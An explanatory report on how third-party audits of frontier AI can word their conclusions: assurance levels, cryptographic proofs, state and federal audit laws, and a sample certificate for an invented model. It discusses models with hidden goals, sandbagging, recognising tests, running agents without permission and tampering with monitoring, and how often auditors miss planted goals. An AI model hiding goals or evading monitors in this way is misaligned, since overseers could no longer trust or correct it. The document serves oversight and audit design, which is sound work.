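Auditors who find no problem must still decide how strongly to word their conclusion. Accountants have two standard ways to do this. After a full audit, they give *reasonable assurance* by stating that, in their opinion, the accounts present the company's finances fairly in all material respects. An error is material if it is large enough to change a reader's decisions. After a review, which is shorter and mostly involves questioning managers and looking for inconsistent figures, they give *limited assurance* by stating only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the accounts are materially wrong.

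Neither is a guarantee. International auditing standards describe reasonable assurance as high but not absolute. Auditors check a sample of transactions, many figures depend on managers' estimates, and managers who conspire can forge the documents that auditors rely on. Accountants plan for this with a formula:

audit risk = risk of a material error × detection risk

Accountants call the miss rate detection risk. Audit risk is the chance that the accounts are materially wrong and the auditor approves them anyway. In the running example, the miss rate is 40%, so the audit risk is 10% × 40%, or 4%. To reduce it to 1%, the auditor would need a miss rate of 10%. An accountant can reduce detection risk by checking more invoices or asking a bank to confirm a balance. An AI auditor can run more tests, but they may all miss the same problem, and there is no independent source like the bank to ask.

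People often read more into an accountant's signature than it means. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* recommends financial auditing as a model for AI and claims that such auditing assures markets that the quarterly reports of Apple and IBM "are true". In the United States, accountants audit a company's annual accounts but only review its quarterly ones, so even saying that they give reasonable assurance about the quarterly reports would be too strong.

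The wording of limited assurance is also easy to abuse. An AI auditor who ran three trivial tests could honestly write that nothing had come to light. An accountant's review is more informative because professional standards specify the work it must include. Brundage and colleagues point out that frontier AI has no generally accepted auditing criteria detailed enough to do the same.

### Four levels of assurance for AI

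Brundage and colleagues proposed the AI Assurance Levels in January 2026 to tie an audit's wording to the work behind it. At each higher level, auditors get more access and take less on trust.

| Level | Length and access | What auditors take on trust | Deception by the company they could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, written reasoning, a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | None that is deliberate |
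| 2: moderate | Months at least; gray-box access, samples of training logs and data, staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them | Cherry-picked test results; policies that staff ignore |
| 3: high | Several years; white-box access to all models, training data, authority to examine any decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs |
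| 4: very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections, several separate teams | That well-studied cryptography is sound and nobody has found a completely new way to cheat | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the highest levels several million dollars a year. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. When they wrote, they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible, but thought heavy investment might make level 3 possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027. METR's access to Anthropic goes beyond level 2 in some respects but falls short of level 3 because Anthropic still keeps some information off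 limits.

In the sample conclusion for level 1, the weakest level, the auditors report that in three weeks they found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At level 2, they confirm that the company followed its own release procedure, at level 3 that there were no large undisclosed training runs, and at level 4 that the company kept to agreed restrictions on fine-tuning. Only the level 1 example is mainly about what the model can do, while the others are about what the company did, which leaves records that an auditor can check.

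### Deception by the company and concealment by the model

The levels mainly measure how well an audit would hold up if the company were dishonest. But even an honest company could have a model with a hidden goal that nobody there knows about.

Higher levels would help with this too. Level 3 auditors could search the training data, which is how the winning teams found the hidden goal in the 2025 auditing game. They could also watch the model in real use for years, which would improve their chance of seeing it act on a rare opportunity. Level 4 would be most useful against a model that acts secretly inside the company. Agents that run without permission use computing power, so a complete account of the company's computing should expose them. Level 3 auditors assume that their monitoring works, although a capable model might have tampered with it. At level 4, red teams attack the monitoring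 to test whether it works.

A goal that the model has not yet acted on is harder to find at any level. Suppose a level 4 audit proves that the company hid nothing, but the auditors' methods miss 78% of hidden goals, the average for the hardest group of AuditBench models. If their false-alarm rate is 10%, an all-clear would lower the probability of a hidden goal only from 10% to 8.8%. Using separate teams, as level 4 does, would protect against a corrupt or compromised auditor, but not against a blind spot that all the teams shared.

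Brundage and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They list unknown weaknesses in the best available alignment techniques among the uncertainties that remain at level 3, and their level 2 auditors look for sandbagging. But an assurance level alone could mislead readers, because auditors can have "very high assurance" about the company's records and very little about the model's goals. Auditors could avoid this by also reporting how often they fail to detect goals planted in models.

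### What cryptography can prove

A certificate also has to identify what the auditors examined. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways an accurate audit of one system can mislead people about a company. The auditors might examine the best-known product while employees use a riskier internal version with broader permissions. The company might also loosen a filter or add a tool after the audit, which can change what the system does even if the model's weights stay the same.

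Cryptography can solve part of this problem. A developer can publish a fingerprint of a model's weights, a short string of characters that would almost certainly be different if any of the weights changed. If w stands for the weights, H(w) for their fingerprint, x for a test question and y for the answer, the developer can then prove two statements together:

H(w) = c and f(w, x) = y

Here c is the published fingerprint and f is the calculation that turns a question into an answer. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets anyone check both statements without seeing the weights. If the public service supplied similar proofs, users could also check that their answers came from the audited model. The developer would need to fingerprint the filters, tools and standing instructions too.

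These proofs take far more computing than running the model. Running the tests on secure hardware that signs a record of the program and its results takes less computing, but then everyone has to trust the hardware. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial of secure hardware for evaluations by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The trial had so far involved only small systems that were not in production.

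Suppose a developer proves that its model refused all 500 requests in a biological weapons test. The proof rules out forged answers and a substitute model. The proof would still be valid if the requests were too easy to refuse, if the model recognised the test, or if the developer had trained the model on those exact requests. The developer might also have run 20 tests and published only the best result. Committing to a list of tests in advance would prevent this selective reporting, and verified training records could reveal whether the model was trained on the requests. But people still have to judge whether refusing these 500 requests is good evidence that the model would refuse a determined attacker.

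Better tests will not remove every doubt, because theorems show that no feasible amount of testing can find certain deliberately planted behaviours. The theorems don't show that a goal which emerged by accident would be equally hard to find.

### What the law requires auditors to attest

Lawmakers have mostly asked for conclusions about procedures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. New York's RAISE Act is similar. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that of the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, only Illinois's requires third-party audits.

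Other states are preparing for audits without yet requiring them. California's SB 813 sets up working groups to write standards for verification organisations, and AB 1405 bars anyone not on a state register from conducting AI audits, according to the Transparency Coalition. Virginia has told a legislative commission to study how the state could license auditors, which might lead to a bill in early 2027.

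The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for more evidence about the model itself. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Companies that sign the code must normally let independent evaluators test any model that could pose systemic risks. The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, so the evaluators do not have to certify that the model is safe.

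The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the bill that would require the most of auditors. It includes an annual audit of whether a developer follows its own framework, much like the one in Illinois. The largest developers, those that have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to assess whether their safeguards keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level.

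| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Role of outside auditors | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | No required audit | Procedures |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted | No required audit | Procedures |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits from 2028 | Check compliance and internal controls | Procedures |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted; standards still to come | Must register before auditing | Auditors and their standards |
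| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Test the riskiest models | Model properties and risk levels |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Bill in committee | Check compliance with the developer's framework | Procedures |
| FRONTIER Act, verification | Bill in committee | Assess whether safeguards are adequate | Risk levels |

### Can an auditor certify an acceptable risk?

The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh this risk, given the probability and size of each.

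Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits a year and might cause an accident costing $1 trillion. On a simple reading of the definition, the risk is acceptable if the chance of the accident is below 2% a year. A verifier would therefore need to distinguish a 1% chance from a 3% chance. None of the methods described so far can do this for an accident caused by a hidden goal. The verifier would also have to estimate the model's benefits, which has little to do with expertise in AI safety. It might also approve a risk in a profitable model that would be unacceptable in a less useful one.

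The signed part of the verifier's report is more modest. The person in charge must certify that the report is accurate and omits nothing material, and that the verifier was qualified, free of conflicts of interest and followed the regulations. An honest verifier can sign all of this. The reporting rules are good whatever one thinks of the definition. They require the report to describe any limits on the verifier's access, and they give the verifier seven days to file a new report after determining that an earlier finding of acceptable risk is no longer valid.

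Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes licensed verification, argues that the bill avoids writing a single testing method into law. It says competing verifiers could improve their methods, and the government could revoke the licences of those whose work proved unreliable. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the bill's sponsors, defended the June draft that preceded it by arguing that private organisations are more agile than a federal regulator. OpenAI supports the independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

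Competition will improve verification only if poor work is discovered. If a careless verifier approves a model that has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there is an 86% chance that five years will pass without one. Smaller incidents might expose the verifier sooner, and the bill requires developers to report the serious ones. But each developer would hire its own verifier, so a lenient one could attract customers in the meantime. Gujarat's pollution auditors had a similar incentive to please the plants that paid them.

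The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Brundage and colleagues warn that without some protection, auditors who face liability far larger than their fees may refuse to examine the riskiest systems. But they recommend protecting only auditors who follow best practices and making sure that either the developer or the auditor remains liable. The bill's immunity seems broader, since a verifier could be careless without committing wilful misconduct.

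A more basic criticism is that the science may not be ready. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) supports outside assessment but warns that it is very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Nat Purser of AVERI, the institute where Brundage works, argues for mandatory audits by citing a similar difficulty. She says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do. That is a good reason not to leave oversight to companies, which now rely mostly on voluntary commitments, but it is also a reason for auditors to claim less about what they have found.

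The bill has been in committee since July, and in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any new law uncertain. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. They also have to decide what happens to state audits. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the July version would stop states from imposing new audit obligations on developers, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Industry groups want a single national standard. Critics of the June draft objected that it would replace the states' minimum with a federal maximum. In November Trahan proposed letting more protective state laws survive, but the new text had not appeared by the end of the month, according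 to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### Two certificates for one model

Suppose three firms spend eight weeks examining an invented model called Larch 2 and find no hidden goal. They could write this:

> Three independent auditors examined Larch 2 and all concluded that it has no hidden goals and cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. They certify that it is safe.

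All of this might be true, but the auditors do not have enough evidence to know it. They could defend the following certificate, which uses the same evidence.

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Scope | The auditors examined the version of Larch 2 with the attached fingerprint, using the tools and instructions in the public service on 1 November 2026. They did not examine internal versions or versions that customers have fine-tuned. |
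| Methods and access | The auditors held 3,000 test conversations, used probes to read the model's internal activity and searched 5% of its training data. The developer withheld the rest of the data. |
| Hidden goals | The auditors found no evidence of a hidden goal. As a group, they also examined 40 test models with the same methods, without knowing which had planted goals. They missed 8 of 20 planted goals (40%, with a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 64%) and raised false alarms on 2 of the 20 other models (10%, with an interval of 1% to 32%). |
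| Behaviour in tests | The auditors found no deception or attempts to evade control in the 3,000 conversations. Their AI judge recognises about 80% of such failures. If it misses the rest at random, the failure rate in similar conversations is below about 0.13%, with 95% confidence. Larch 2 mentioned a possible test in 900 conversations. |
| Capabilities | With its safeguards off and a budget of 50 million tokens per task, Larch 2 completed 110 of 200 cybersecurity tasks. The auditors do not certify an upper limit on its abilities. |
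| Assumptions | Natural hidden goals are about as easy to find as the planted ones. Larch 2 behaves in ordinary use as it did in the tests. The developer did not train it on the test questions. |
| Independence | The developer chose and paid all three firms, which used the same AI judge. It read a draft and requested no changes. |
| Expiry | The certificate expires on 1 May 2027, or earlier if the developer changes the weights, tools or safeguards, or if a new method or incident contradicts a finding. |

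The first certificate mentions three auditors, so a regulator might multiply their likelihood ratios as though they were independent. The second gives a miss rate for the whole group, which already reflects any errors the auditors share on the planted goals. A regulator who started with a 10% probability of a hidden goal would now put it at 4.7%. Because the auditors examined only 40 test models, that probability could reasonably be anywhere from 2.1% to 9.4%, using the most and least favourable ends of the two intervals. With 100 models of each kind and the same error rates, the range would narrow to between 3.4% and 6.3%.

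More test models would not help verify the first assumption, that natural goals are about as easy to find as planted ones. An auditor who finds it implausible could decline to give an opinion, as accountants can when they cannot get enough evidence. The auditors of Larch 2, for example, could certify its cybersecurity score but give no conclusion about hidden goals. If the developer had withheld training data without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues would want the auditors to count that against it.

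Few people will read a certificate this long. Brundage and colleagues suggest a standard public summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions, and say auditors could attest that a company's summary is fair. A fair summary for Larch 2 might be that three auditors found no hidden goal, using methods that missed 40% of the goals planted in test models. The auditors could refuse to endorse a version that left out the 40% miss rate.
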